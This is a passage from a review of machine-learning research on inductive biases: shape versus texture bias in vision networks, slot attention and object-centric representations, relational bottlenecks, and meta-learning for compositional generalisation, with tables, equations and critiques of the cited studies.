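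Burgert's team instead removed one cue at a time from 800 ordinary photographs. Cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted its global shape, and using a 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes. A smoothing filter reduced texture but preserved strong edges, and converting the picture to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people each saw one version of each photograph for a fifth of a second, then chose from a list of category names without icons or answered "not clear".

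The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each observer kept, for people and five of the 12 networks.

| Observer | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
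| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet, another convolutional network | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Losing local shape did by far the most damage to the standard ResNet-50. A network that relied only on surface texture would have lost less accuracy, because shuffled pieces keep their texture. With newer training, the same design kept more than twice as much accuracy. Without local shape, EfficientNet did no better than the standard ResNet-50, so a network's design may matter too. CLIP came closest to people. Burgert and colleagues attribute this to its training on captions, but it was also trained on a far larger dataset.

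The comparison between cues is not clear-cut, because the treatments were not equally strong. When the team measured them at similar settings, the filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. Although texture was not the standard ResNet-50's most important cue, the network did depend on it more than people do, since suppressing texture reduced the network's accuracy by about 20% and people's by only 2%.

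The best cue also varies with the type of image. Networks trained on medical images generally depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture. A strong shape bias could be a disadvantage in these fields.

The human results suggest that robustness comes from having several cues to use, rather than from preferring shape when two cues conflict. People performed nearly as well when any single cue other than local shape was missing, presumably because they could use the others.

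### A new test of shape and texture

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to the scoring as well as the pictures. A network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that gets 80% and 20% right. A network's score can therefore rise because it has become worse at recognising texture, even if it is no better at recognising shape. When the team degraded networks by storing their numbers less precisely, the networks' accuracy fell but their apparent shape bias rose.

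The pictures were often unclear. People's agreement about which texture they saw was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kim's team made a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 source images from 20 categories. Ten categories have distinctive shapes, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten have distinctive textures, such as strawberries and brain coral. Agreement about texture rose to 0.80.

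The new test also scores shape and texture separately. If the correct label is in position $r_i$ when a network ranks all its possible labels for picture $i$, the score over $N$ pictures is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

A correct first choice earns 1, a correct second choice 1/2, and a correct hundredth choice 1/100. Unlike the old ratio, this score distinguishes a network that uses both cues well from one that uses neither well.

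The standard ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference. The tests also give different results for adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny changes designed to fool it. Networks trained this way appear much more shape-biased on the old test, but Kim and colleagues found no significant change on the new one. Some of the apparent link between shape bias and robustness may therefore come from the old test.

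Across 32 versions of ResNet-50, those that used both shape and texture well tended to be more accurate on ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy measures performance on ordinary photographs, so this result doesn't show that they were more robust. The new test takes its shape and texture scores from different categories, such as clocks and strawberries, so a difference between the scores may partly reflect how easy each category is to recognise. Kim's team also judged the test partly by whether its results matched what they expected from each training method.

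### Does shape bias predict or cause robustness?

Shape bias and robustness can develop together. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed an open version of CLIP through 65 rounds of training. Its texture bias and its sensitivity to noise both peaked early and then declined, with a correlation of 0.62. This doesn't show that one caused the other, because any two properties that decline together during training will be correlated. As the model became more robust, its responses also matched people's ratings of image quality less closely. A wider comparison by Paul Gavrikov and Janis Keuper in 2024, which Burgert's team cites, found that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts generalisation.

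Recent attempts to promote shape bias have had mixed results. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning*, trained a small network to match photographs with typical silhouettes. Of the networks they compared, it was the only one that favoured shape over texture, and it had the highest average accuracy on 17 sets of altered images. But the silhouettes came from a separate program for outlining objects, which gave the network information that the other networks did not have. After long training, it was also less accurate on ordinary photographs than a standard method (71.8% compared with 77.0%). Starting with silhouettes and then switching to the standard method gave 78.0%, which suggests that shape may be most useful early in learning.

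A network can also gain a little accuracy on corrupted images without becoming more robust. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed two training methods meant to encourage the use of shape, but did not measure shape bias. The better method raised accuracy on corrupted images from 68.3% to 69.1%, but raised it more on clean images, from 84.8% to 86.2%, so corruption reduced accuracy slightly more than before. The other method, which trains a network to respond similarly to an image and a blurred copy, improved performance on blurred images but worsened it on noisy ones.

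In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) made a network rely more on shape without directly aiming to. One of their methods trains the network to treat two categories as similar if their written descriptions are similar. This raised accuracy on artistic versions of ImageNet objects from 10.6% to 15.0%. But accuracy on the network's ordinary test also rose, from 58.7% to 65.6%, and the network may have learned much more from the descriptions than a preference for shape.

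The evidence so far suggests that shape bias often accompanies robustness because some kinds of training produce both. Shape bias does not reliably predict robustness, and Mummadi's edge maps are good evidence that increasing it is not enough to protect a network from noise, blur and bad weather. It can help more directly when the new images have little texture. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared a standard network with one whose detectors covered wider areas, which encourages the use of shape. The second network was more accurate on sketches (57.6% against 54.5%) and silhouettes (95.0% against 92.9%), but much less accurate on dog breeds (45.0% against 71.5%), which often have similar outlines.

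## Do separate representations of objects and relations help with new combinations?

A preference for shape affects how a network classifies one object, but most scenes contain several. A network trained on images of a red cube beside a blue sphere may later have to process a blue cube beside a red sphere. Handling such new combinations of familiar parts is called compositional generalisation. Babies divide a scene into separate objects within months of birth, and Goyal and Bengio expect machines that do the same to handle new situations better. An object-centric representation builds in the assumption that scenes consist of separate objects by giving each object its own vector, called a slot.

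### How slot attention separates objects

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known way to fill the slots. An ordinary vision network first turns the picture into $N$ vectors, one for each patch. The method then repeats a short procedure, typically three times, to sort these patches into $K$ slots. The slots start as random numbers drawn from a single distribution, so no slot is reserved for a particular kind of object.

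Slot $j$ sends a query $q_j$, and patch $i$ supplies a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. If keys and queries have $D$ numbers each, the matching scores and attention weights are

$$M_{ij} = \frac{k_i \cdot q_j}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{il}}}.$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the slots, whereas in ordinary attention it would run over the patches. Each patch's weights therefore sum to one across the slots, so the slots compete, with any weight one slot gains being lost by the others. With ordinary attention, every slot could attend to the most conspicuous object and leave out the rest of the picture.

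Each slot then takes a weighted average of the patch values and uses it to update its contents:

$$u_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} A_{lj}}\, v_i, \qquad s_j \leftarrow \text{GRU}(s_j, u_j).$$

The GRU is a small recurrent network that combines the slot's old contents with the new information. All slots share the same GRU.

Updating the slots can turn a small chance difference in their matching scores into a clean division of objects between them. Suppose one patch of a picture shows a red cube and another shows a blue sphere. The cube patch matches slot 1 with a score of 3 and slot 2 with a score of 1, and the sphere patch has the opposite scores. Slot 1 then gets 88% of the cube patch and 12% of the sphere patch. This update makes slot 1 more like the cube, so its next query matches the cube patch better. If the cube patch's scores become 5 and 0, slot 1's share of it rises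 above 99%.

Locatello's team trained one version of this system without labels. A decoder turns each slot into a partial image and a mask that marks where that image belongs. The system then uses the masks to combine the partial images into one. Training reduces the difference between this combined image and the original. On scenes with up to six simple solids, the masks matched the true objects with a score of 98.8, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Replacing slot attention with ordinary layers lowered the score to 60.4.

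### From a red cube and a blue sphere to a blue cube

All slots use the same format, so a network that has learned to read colour from one slot can read it from any other. In a world with 192 kinds of object, there are about 260 billion ways to fill five places in a row, but a network that reads one slot at a time only has to learn the 192 kinds. Slots also keep track of which properties belong to the same object. A single list of everything in the picture, such as "red, blue, cube, sphere", would be the same for a red cube and a blue sphere as for a blue cube and a red sphere.

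A blue cube is a harder case because the new combination lies within a single slot. Slot attention separates objects from one another, but it has no step that separates an object's colour from its shape. If different parts of the slot's vector encode colour and shape, a network that learned "blue" from spheres can recognise it on a cube. But the vector might instead have one pattern for red cubes and another for blue spheres, in which case slots don't help. Also, if every cube in the training data is red, the network may identify cubes by colour and ignore shape, just as it could use grass to detect cows.

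Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, tested whether networks of that time separated properties in this way. They trained more than 2,000 models to report properties such as an object's size, colour and position, using 17 approaches, none of which had slots. Some of the approaches aim for disentanglement, which means giving each property its own coordinate. On the most realistic images, photographs of objects attached to a robot arm, every approach did much worse on new combinations than on familiar ones. The disentanglement methods did no better than ordinary supervised training.

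The team also tested property values outside the training range, such as objects larger than any the network had seen. The networks usually still reported the other properties correctly, but gave the unfamiliar one a value from the familiar range. To measure this, Schott and colleagues computed

$$r = \frac{|\hat{y} - \bar{y}|}{|y - \bar{y}|},$$

where $y$ is the true value, $\hat{y}$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the training average. If a network trained on sizes 1 to 3 reports a size of 3 for an object of size 5, then $r$ is 1/3. Nearly all predictions had an $r$ below 1, so they fell too close to the average. When the researchers supplied a representation that really did give each property its own coordinate, a small network could read off the properties of the test objects almost perfectly. The difficulty was in learning such a representation from pictures.

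Slots might limit errors in a similar way. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) describes the hypothesis that if one object looks unlike anything in training, the representations of the other objects should stay reliable. Andrea Dittadi and colleagues tested this in 2022 and found that slots were generally robust to changes in individual objects. When a change affected the whole picture, robustness varied a lot between methods.

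### A test with held-out combinations

*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of slots on new combinations. It uses generated pictures from three synthetic worlds and questions about the objects' properties, number and positions. In one world, CLEVRTex, 8 shapes, 3 sizes and 8 materials make 192 kinds of object. The researchers kept 20% of these for the test and trained on 80% (easy), 40% (medium) or 20% (hard). Every shape, size and material in the test also appeared in training, but never in the same combinations. Each training set had 40,000 images, so the harder sets were less varied but no smaller.

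The comparison starts from DINOv2, a vision encoder pretrained on a huge collection of unlabelled photographs. It describes a picture with 256 patch vectors, called a dense representation. The object-centric version condenses the same output into seven slots. A transformer with either two or five layers then learns to answer the questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about new combinations in CLEVRTex.

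| Input to the answering network | Two layers: easy | Medium | Hard | Five layers: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 42.1 | 41.5 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| DINOv2 patches | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| Seven slots | 76.5 | 71.2 | 55.6 | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |
| True properties of every object | 94.6 | 89.0 | 70.2 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 76.2 |

With the small answering network, slots scored 7.0, 12.3 and 5.6 percentage points higher than patches. With the larger one, the differences were −2.9, +3.0 and +0.1 points. Slots make information about objects easier to use, but a network with more layers can extract most of it from patches.

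Slots did best in CLEVRTex. In the other two worlds, they gained at most 1.6 points over dense representations with the small network, and the difference ranged from −3.5 to +0.4 points with the larger one. Results with a second encoder, SigLIP2, were broadly similar, but in Super-CLEVR its dense version stayed ahead of slots by 0.8 to 4.4 points on all three splits when the answering network was large.

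Having fewer vectors to process does not by itself explain the gains. When Kapl and colleagues condensed DINOv2's patches into seven vectors with an ordinary attention layer, the small network's accuracy on CLEVRTex fell by between 1.2 and 4.8 points. Seven slots may also be too few. With 11, the larger network scored 85.7% on the easy split, about the same as with the dense patches, and 56.8% on the hard one.

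Slots also need less computation, since a training step with the dense patches takes about four times as much. On the easy split of Super-CLEVR, the dense version needed 1.5 times the computation to reach the slots' best score, and was 3.5 points ahead after using three times as much. But these figures cover only the answering network, not the 300,000 training steps that produced the slots. Those steps also used pictures from the synthetic worlds, while DINOv2 itself was not trained further, so part of the slots' advantage may come from this extra training on relevant pictures.

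Much of the advantage of slots also appears on familiar combinations. In CLEVRTex, slots improved the small network's accuracy on these by 5.1, 6.3 and 2.8 points, which is between half and three quarters of the improvement on new combinations.

The last row of the table comes from an oracle, a network that is given the true properties of every object and so doesn't have to extract them from an image. On the hard split, the larger oracle scored 99.6% on familiar combinations but only 76.2% on new ones. Even a perfect representation of objects would therefore not be enough for a network to handle new combinations as well as familiar ones. A network trained on only about 38 kinds of object can learn which properties tend to go together and rely on those correlations when it answers.

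More varied training data made a bigger difference than slots did. With the larger answering network, the dense version's accuracy was 30 points higher on the easy split than on the hard one. Nearly all the models did at least as well when trained on about 16,000 images from the easy split as when trained on all 40,000 from the medium one.

### Robots and real photographs

Robots are a more practical test, because a change in lighting or a new tablecloth can make a trained robot fail. Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, trained a robot arm on four tasks, such as stacking bowls in a pan, with 50 demonstrations of each. They then added distracting objects and changed the textures and lighting. Slots learned from ordinary photographs gave an overall success rate of 48%, clearly better than DINOv2. Slots that had also learned from robot videos reached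 56%, but ResNet-50, a much older design trained on ImageNet, did about as well. Each task had only 12 attempts per condition, so small differences mean little. Chapin and colleagues conclude that slots make robots more robust to changes of appearance, but they also found that one slot often represents several objects in cluttered scenes.

Li, Chapin and colleagues (2026), in *More Structure, Not More Capacity*, changed only the visual encoder of a simulated robot that had to pick up a cube and carry it to a target. The robot succeeded in 55.0% of attempts with slots, 32.6% with one vector for each camera's whole view, and 31.7% with 16 patches per camera. There were more patch vectors than slots, so the number of vectors doesn't explain the result. The test positions came from the same random procedure as the training positions, so this is good evidence that slots help robots learn, but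 not that they help under changed conditions. On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, the slot-based robot succeeded in 5.3% of attempts. It usually failed to grasp the cube because its arm hid the cube from the camera and the slots had no memory of where the cube had been.

There may be better ways than slots to find the objects in photographs. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) compared slots with HQES, a program trained to outline objects on about 151,000 images with outlines already marked. In crowded synthetic scenes that HQES had not trained on, it scored 63.8 for how well its outlines overlapped the true objects, while the best slot method scored 29.9. HQES learned to divide pictures into objects from labelled data instead of from competition between slots. It still divides them into objects, so this result does not make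 the assumption of separate objects useless.

The team then tested whether separating objects protects a classifier from misleading backgrounds. They cut out each object, placed it on a grey background and gave it to CLIP. They tried two ways of choosing which cut-out to classify. One picks the cut-out for which a group of models has the lowest uncertainty. The other uses the correct answer and picks the cut-out for which CLIP gives that answer the highest probability.

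| What CLIP classifies | Waterbirds (worst group) | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 83.6% | 91.9% | 17.6% |
| Slot cut-out, chosen by certainty | 83.8% | 84.0% | 52.4% |
| HQES cut-out, chosen by certainty | 86.8% | 88.6% | 60.4% |
| Slot cut-out, chosen using the answer | 92.1% | 93.8% | 57.7% |
| HQES cut-out, chosen using the answer | 96.0% | 95.2% | 68.0% |

Rubinstein and colleagues present the bottom two rows as a measure of cut-out quality, not as a practical method. Those rows still overstate how well the approach works, because using the correct answer to pick the best of several attempts would raise the score even if the cut-outs were poor. In the rows without that help, removing the background raised accuracy a lot on ImageNet-D and slightly on Waterbirds, but lowered it on ImageNet-9. Separating the objects can help a lot, but only if the system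 can also identify which one matters.

Removing the background can also show how much it lowers accuracy. CLIP is 15.0 points less accurate on animals in unusual places, such as a polar bear on dirt, than on the same species in their usual surroundings. With HQES cut-outs on a grey background, the gap was still 8.5 points. More than half of the original gap therefore seems to have another cause. Perhaps the animals in the unusual photographs are harder to recognise.

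Chapin and colleagues also tried cut-outs from a segmentation program on their robots, and these failed. But the team had deliberately left out each object's position, which a robot arm needs, so this wasn't a fair comparison with slots.

*Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2026) tested slots inside models that answer questions about real photographs. One test, SugarCrepe, asks which of two captions fits a picture. The wrong caption swaps, adds or replaces an object or property. With the language model Qwen2-7B, the ordinary DINOv2 encoder scored 88.1%, the best slot method scored 83.2%, and a model given random noise instead of a picture scored 53.3%. On pictures with unusual textures and backgrounds, slots scored 57.3% and DINOv2 scored 58.4%, but the model given noise scored 51.0%, so there was little room for a difference to appear.

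DINOv2 used 196 vectors per picture in these tests and the slot methods used seven, so the slot methods may have done worse because they kept less detail. Singh and colleagues also found that the slot method that was best at outlining objects answered questions less well than several others, so a method can evidently be good at finding objects without being as good at describing them usefully.

### Passing on only the relations

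Many rules depend on how objects compare and not on what they are. A child who understands "same" can apply it to two toys they have never seen. In 2024, Taylor Webb and colleagues argued that networks learn such rules better if their later stages receive comparisons between the inputs but not the inputs themselves. They call this the relational bottleneck. In its simplest form, an encoder turns each input $x_i$ into a vector $z_i$, and the network computes

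$$R_{ij} = z_i \cdot z_j.$$

Only the table of numbers $R$ goes on to the later stages.

Suppose a network is trained only on triangles and squares to judge whether two symbols are the same. The encoder turns a triangle into $(0.8, 0.6)$ and a square into $(0.6, -0.8)$. Then $R_{12}$ is 1 for two triangles or two squares and 0 for one of each, and the later stage might learn to answer "same" whenever $R_{12}$ is above 0.5. The network is then given a spiral, encoded as $(0, 1)$, and a cross, encoded as $(0.96, 0.28)$. Two spirals give 1, while a spiral and a cross give 0.28, so both answers are right. The later stage cannot detect that the symbols are new. A network whose later stage received the full vectors could have memorised the answers for triangles and squares, which would not help with spirals.

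The encoder still has to tell the new symbols apart, and the bottleneck doesn't ensure that it will. If the encoder had encoded the spiral as $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the cross as $(0.6, 0.8)$, their dot product would be 0.96 and the network would classify them as the same. An encoder trained only to separate triangles from squares could easily make this mistake.

Webb, Ishan Sinha and Jonathan Cohen introduced an earlier design, the emergent symbol binding network, in 2021. Its memory has two columns, one for encoded pictures and one for codes written by a separate controller. When a picture arrives, the network compares it with the stored pictures and sends the controller the codes of those that match, but never the pictures themselves. If the first two pictures are both triangles, the controller gets back the code it wrote for the first, so it can recognise the repeat without knowing the shape.

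The researchers tested this network on pictures of 100 characters, with tasks such as judging whether two were the same and completing patterns like ABA. In the hardest tests, it trained on only a handful of the characters and was then tested on the rest. Its accuracy stayed close to perfect, while LSTMs, transformers and other models did much worse. In 2022, Giancarlo Kerg and colleagues showed that a simpler network, which passed on little more than $R$, could generalise even better on tasks like these. This suggests that the bottleneck matters more than the special memory.

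The product $z_i \cdot z_j$ is the same in either order, so it can represent "same" but not "larger than". The Abstractor, which Awni Altabaa, Webb, Cohen and John Lafferty proposed in 2023, solves this by giving each input both a query and a key. Its output for input $i$ is

$$a_i = \sum_j \text{softmax}_j\big(q(x_i) \cdot k(x_j)\big)\, s_j.$$

The Abstractor replaces the value that a standard transformer computes from input $j$ with a learned vector $s_j$ that doesn't depend on the input, so the output reflects only how the inputs compare. It learned to sort sequences of objects from far fewer examples than a transformer needed, though this doesn't show that it can cope with changed conditions. It also did better on mathematics problems.

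In the character tasks, these networks had a considerable advantage because the researchers had already divided the scene into objects, with a single character in the middle of each picture. Webb, Shanka Mondal and Cohen removed this advantage in 2023 by using slot attention to find the objects before comparing them. The combined system could apply learned rules to new objects in more complicated scenes. This presumably depends on the slots separating the objects correctly, because the network can't compare two objects that are in the same slot.

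The bottleneck also discards information that many tasks need. Three identical red cubes and three identical blue ones can produce the same $R$, so a robot told to fetch something red could not use $R$ to find it. A designer can add a second path that carries the objects' features, but then the later stages can again memorise particular objects. The product also compares whole vectors, so a rule such as "these two match in colour" works only if the encoder or a later projection ignores shape. Some language models develop symbol-like mechanisms of this kind without anyone building them in, which raises doubts about how necessary the special designs are.

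### Rules with exceptions

Real rules also tend to have exceptions, which a purely relational system may be unable to store. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) analyses this with a simple model of learning in neural networks. The rule is that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Suppose that in training, each of nine teams, A to I, beats the next one in the alphabet, but F also beats D. Teams D, E and F form a loop, as in rock, paper, scissors. A good learner should remember that loop and still predict that C beats G.

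The learner gives each team $j$ a rank $r_j$. Its score for $j$ against $k$ is positive if it expects $j$ to win:

$$f_{jk} = \begin{cases} r_j - r_k & \text{for a new pair,} \\ m\,y_{jk} + (1-m)(r_j - r_k) & \text{for a training pair,} \end{cases} \qquad m = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + 1/c}.$$

Here $y_{jk}$ is $1$ if $j$ won in training and $-1$ if it lost. The number $\alpha$ runs from 0, where the network represents the two teams separately, to 1, where it represents only the particular pairing. The constant $c$ is large when training penalises large weights only slightly, and $m$ is the share of the answer that comes from memory.

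At $\alpha = 0$, the learner has only ranks. It gives D, E and F the same rank, so it predicts, with a score of 2, that C beats G. However, it cannot store the fact that F beat D. At $\alpha = 1$, the learner has only a list of past results, so it gives every new pair a score of zero.

The values in between have a less obvious problem. If the learner fits all the training results exactly, the theory gives these ranks at $\alpha = 0.15$, which is typical of a simple network:

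| Team | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | −0.15 | −0.55 | −1.15 |

The ranks rise from D to F when they should fall or stay level. This pulls C down and pushes G up, because C is known only to be better than D, and G only to be worse than F. The score for C over G is still positive, but only 0.30. At $\alpha = 0.4$ it is about −0.03, so the learner wrongly predicts that G beats C, even though the exception in the middle of the list involved neither team.

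A stronger penalty on large weights can cause errors here, although it usually helps a network with new examples of a familiar kind. At $\alpha = 0.15$, reducing $c$ from 100 to 5 cuts the contribution of memory from 94% to 43%. The learner then relies more on ranks that are wrong inside the loop, and the bias in the ranks of C and G also gets worse.

Cheng and Lippl found similar errors when they trained small language models further on results between sports teams and between poker hands. When the results contained no exceptions to the rule, the models applied it correctly to new pairs. With an exception, they still did better than chance on pairs with both items above the loop or both below it. On pairs from opposite sides of the loop, some models did well and others were consistently wrong, scoring below 50%. The models did worse when teams were added above and below the loop than when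 the loop was lengthened, as the theory predicts.

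## Can a network learn to combine known parts as people do?

Slots and relational bottlenecks build structure into a network's design. Another approach keeps an ordinary design and trains the network to combine parts, using thousands of small tasks. Most of this work concerns language, where people make new combinations all the time. For example, a child who has just learned "skip" also understands "skip backwards".

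### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain people's ability to combine known parts. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also seems to understand "Mary loves John", and vice versa. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and wanted a theory of the mind to explain it.

A symbolic system, which forms thoughts by arranging symbols according to rules, offers an explanation. To represent the sentence as $L(j, m)$, it needs a symbol for loving, a symbol for each person and a rule for combining them. The same symbols and rule also give $L(m, j)$. A network doesn't have to represent the parts. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates this with a language of only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A network could store them as four unrelated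 items. It would then understand the whole language, but this wouldn't explain why every speaker understands all four sentences and never just three.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically by implementing a symbolic system, so their challenge is about explanation as well as behaviour. Their argument has a weak point, because someone could also design a symbolic system with gaps, for instance by adding a rule that only John can come first. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that such a rule would make the system more complex and need special justification. But this answer relies on a preference for simple systems, so the symbolic explanation needs an inductive bias too.

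### Learning to jump twice

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned the challenge into a test called SCAN in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). A network has to translate commands into actions, so that "jump twice and run" becomes JUMP JUMP RUN. When Lake and Baroni divided the commands at random between training and test, recurrent networks got nearly all the new ones right. The networks did very badly when the test commands needed longer sequences of actions than those in training. They also failed on commands such as "jump twice" when their training had included "run twice" and "look twice" but "jump" only on its own.

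*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) traces this failure to how the networks represent words. A network that encounters "jump" only by itself in training doesn't learn to represent it like "run" or "look", so what it learned about those verbs doesn't carry over to "jump". The same team also tested new combinations of words that had appeared in longer training commands, such as "around" and "right". Recurrent networks failed here too, as *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) recounts, so the problem was not limited to learning a single new verb.

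A high score on SCAN is weak evidence of a general ability to combine parts. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, reversed the task, so that networks had to work out the command from the actions. Networks that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reverse task.

### Practice with changing words

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tried to use meta-learning to teach a network to combine known parts. Meta-learning means training a system on many tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains the network on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In each episode, four invented words stand for colours and three for functions that rearrange or repeat colours. The network sees 14 examples and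 has to interpret new commands.

The table shows a shortened episode. It uses the grammar that Lake and Baroni gave to people and kept out of the network's training.

| Example | Output |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
| zup | yellow |
| wif fep | green green green |
| wif blicket dax | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | blue green red green |

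Suppose the new command is "zup blicket lug kiki wif fep". The examples suggest that "fep" repeats a colour three times, "blicket" puts one colour on both sides of another, and "kiki" swaps whatever comes before and after it. The last example also shows that "kiki" applies after "blicket". "Zup blicket lug" gives yellow blue yellow and "wif fep" gives green green green, so the answer is green green green yellow blue yellow. As with "jump" in SCAN, the examples show "zup" only on its own.

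The network, a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, receives the examples and the new command as one long input. If $S_e$ is the set of examples in episode $e$ and $Q_e$ is the set of new commands $x$ with their target outputs $y$, training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$-\sum_e \sum_{(x,y)\in Q_e} \log p_\theta(y \mid x, S_e).$$

Training rewards the network for giving the target output a high probability. In the next episode "fep" may be a colour and "dax" a function, so memorising what the words mean is useless. Working out the meanings from the examples and combining them helps in every episode. After training, Lake and Baroni freeze the parameters, so the network has to learn any new grammar from the examples in its input.

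They also wanted the network to make human-like mistakes. In 80% of cases the target was the correct output. In the rest, it was either a word-by-word translation, with one colour for each word, or the output of the rules with some functions' arguments possibly switched.

### How people did on the same task

Lake and Baroni tested 25 people on 10 new commands. They compared the answers with a large sample of the network's.

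| Measure | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than in any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that translated word by word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors with "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

Commands that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the network. A transformer trained only on the 14 examples, without the earlier episodes, got every new command wrong in all ten runs.

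The researchers set the rate of mistakes in training to match the rate they measured in people, so the similar accuracy is less impressive than it seems. When the most systematic of ten trained networks gave only its best answer to each command, it made no mistakes. A symbolic model with the same kinds of mistake built in predicted people's answers about as well as the network did. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn human patterns of error, but not that those errors arise from learning to combine parts.

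In another experiment, 29 people guessed the outputs of seven commands without seeing any examples. Most used one colour for each word and kept the words' order, and nearly all gave every command a different output. A network trained on some participants' guesses predicted other participants' guesses much better than a symbolic model built on these three preferences did. This result is stronger evidence for using the method to model people, because the network learned patterns that nobody had written into the symbolic model.

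*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a different meta-trained network that handled new combinations of colours and animals. Like people, it learned better when similar examples were grouped than when they were mixed.

The longer answers exceeded the lengths in the 14 examples, but the network had already seen such lengths in training, where episodes included answers of up to eight colours. When the team tested SCAN commands whose outputs were longer than any in training, the network got all of them wrong.

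It did far better with new uses of words:

| SCAN test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Random new commands | 100.0% | 99.98% |
| "jump" seen only on its own | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| New commands with "around right" | 48.9% | 99.96% |
| New commands with "opposite right" | 0.0% | 99.9% |

To create the practice episodes for SCAN, Lake and Baroni swapped the meanings of words such as "jump", "run" and "left" while keeping those of words such as "twice" and "around". "Jump" therefore appeared in every position where "run" could. By deciding which words were interchangeable, the researchers supplied the knowledge that the earlier networks lacked, so the inductive bias came from how they altered the data.

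Lake and Baroni acknowledge this kind of limit. They conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the commands in it go beyond the examples it provides, but that meta-learning alone won't enable a standard network to generalise to new kinds of episode.

### Repeating three times or five, but not four

Critics argue that the network is unreliable even within those limits. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) found that 179 of the 200 episodes used to check the network repeated a combination of functions from training, apart from the choice of words and colours. In one of the episodes the network got only 41% of answers right, often treating a word that meant "twice" as if it meant "three times". The team seems to have tested the version trained to make human-like mistakes, so some errors were expected. But only about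 a fifth of that version's training targets contained deliberate mistakes, too few to explain a score of 41%.

Goodale and Mascarenhas avoided this problem by testing the version trained only on correct answers. They kept the examples from the human experiment and tried 100 other commands, each with every assignment of words to colours. The network always got 51 of the commands right and always got 25 wrong. Whether it got the other 24 right depended on the assignment.

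Small changes to a command greatly affected the network's accuracy. The network could interpret "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", but when "dax" replaced the first "zup", it gave the correct answer for only 46% of assignments. Accuracy was 62% when the colour shown only on its own was green and 16% when it was yellow, although no colour has a special role in the grammar. In an email exchange, Lake suggested shuffling the examples in case the network had trouble with that particular order. Shuffling raised accuracy from 46% to 64%, which showed that the network was sensitive to an order that should not matter.

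The network also had trouble with new functions. In training, functions produced between two and eight colours. The network could learn a function that repeated a colour three times, but not one that repeated it nine times or left it unchanged. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without any functions of length four, the networks couldn't reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, even though their training included shorter and longer functions. A network trained with all lengths from two to eight equally common, instead of mostly short ones, had trouble at every length.

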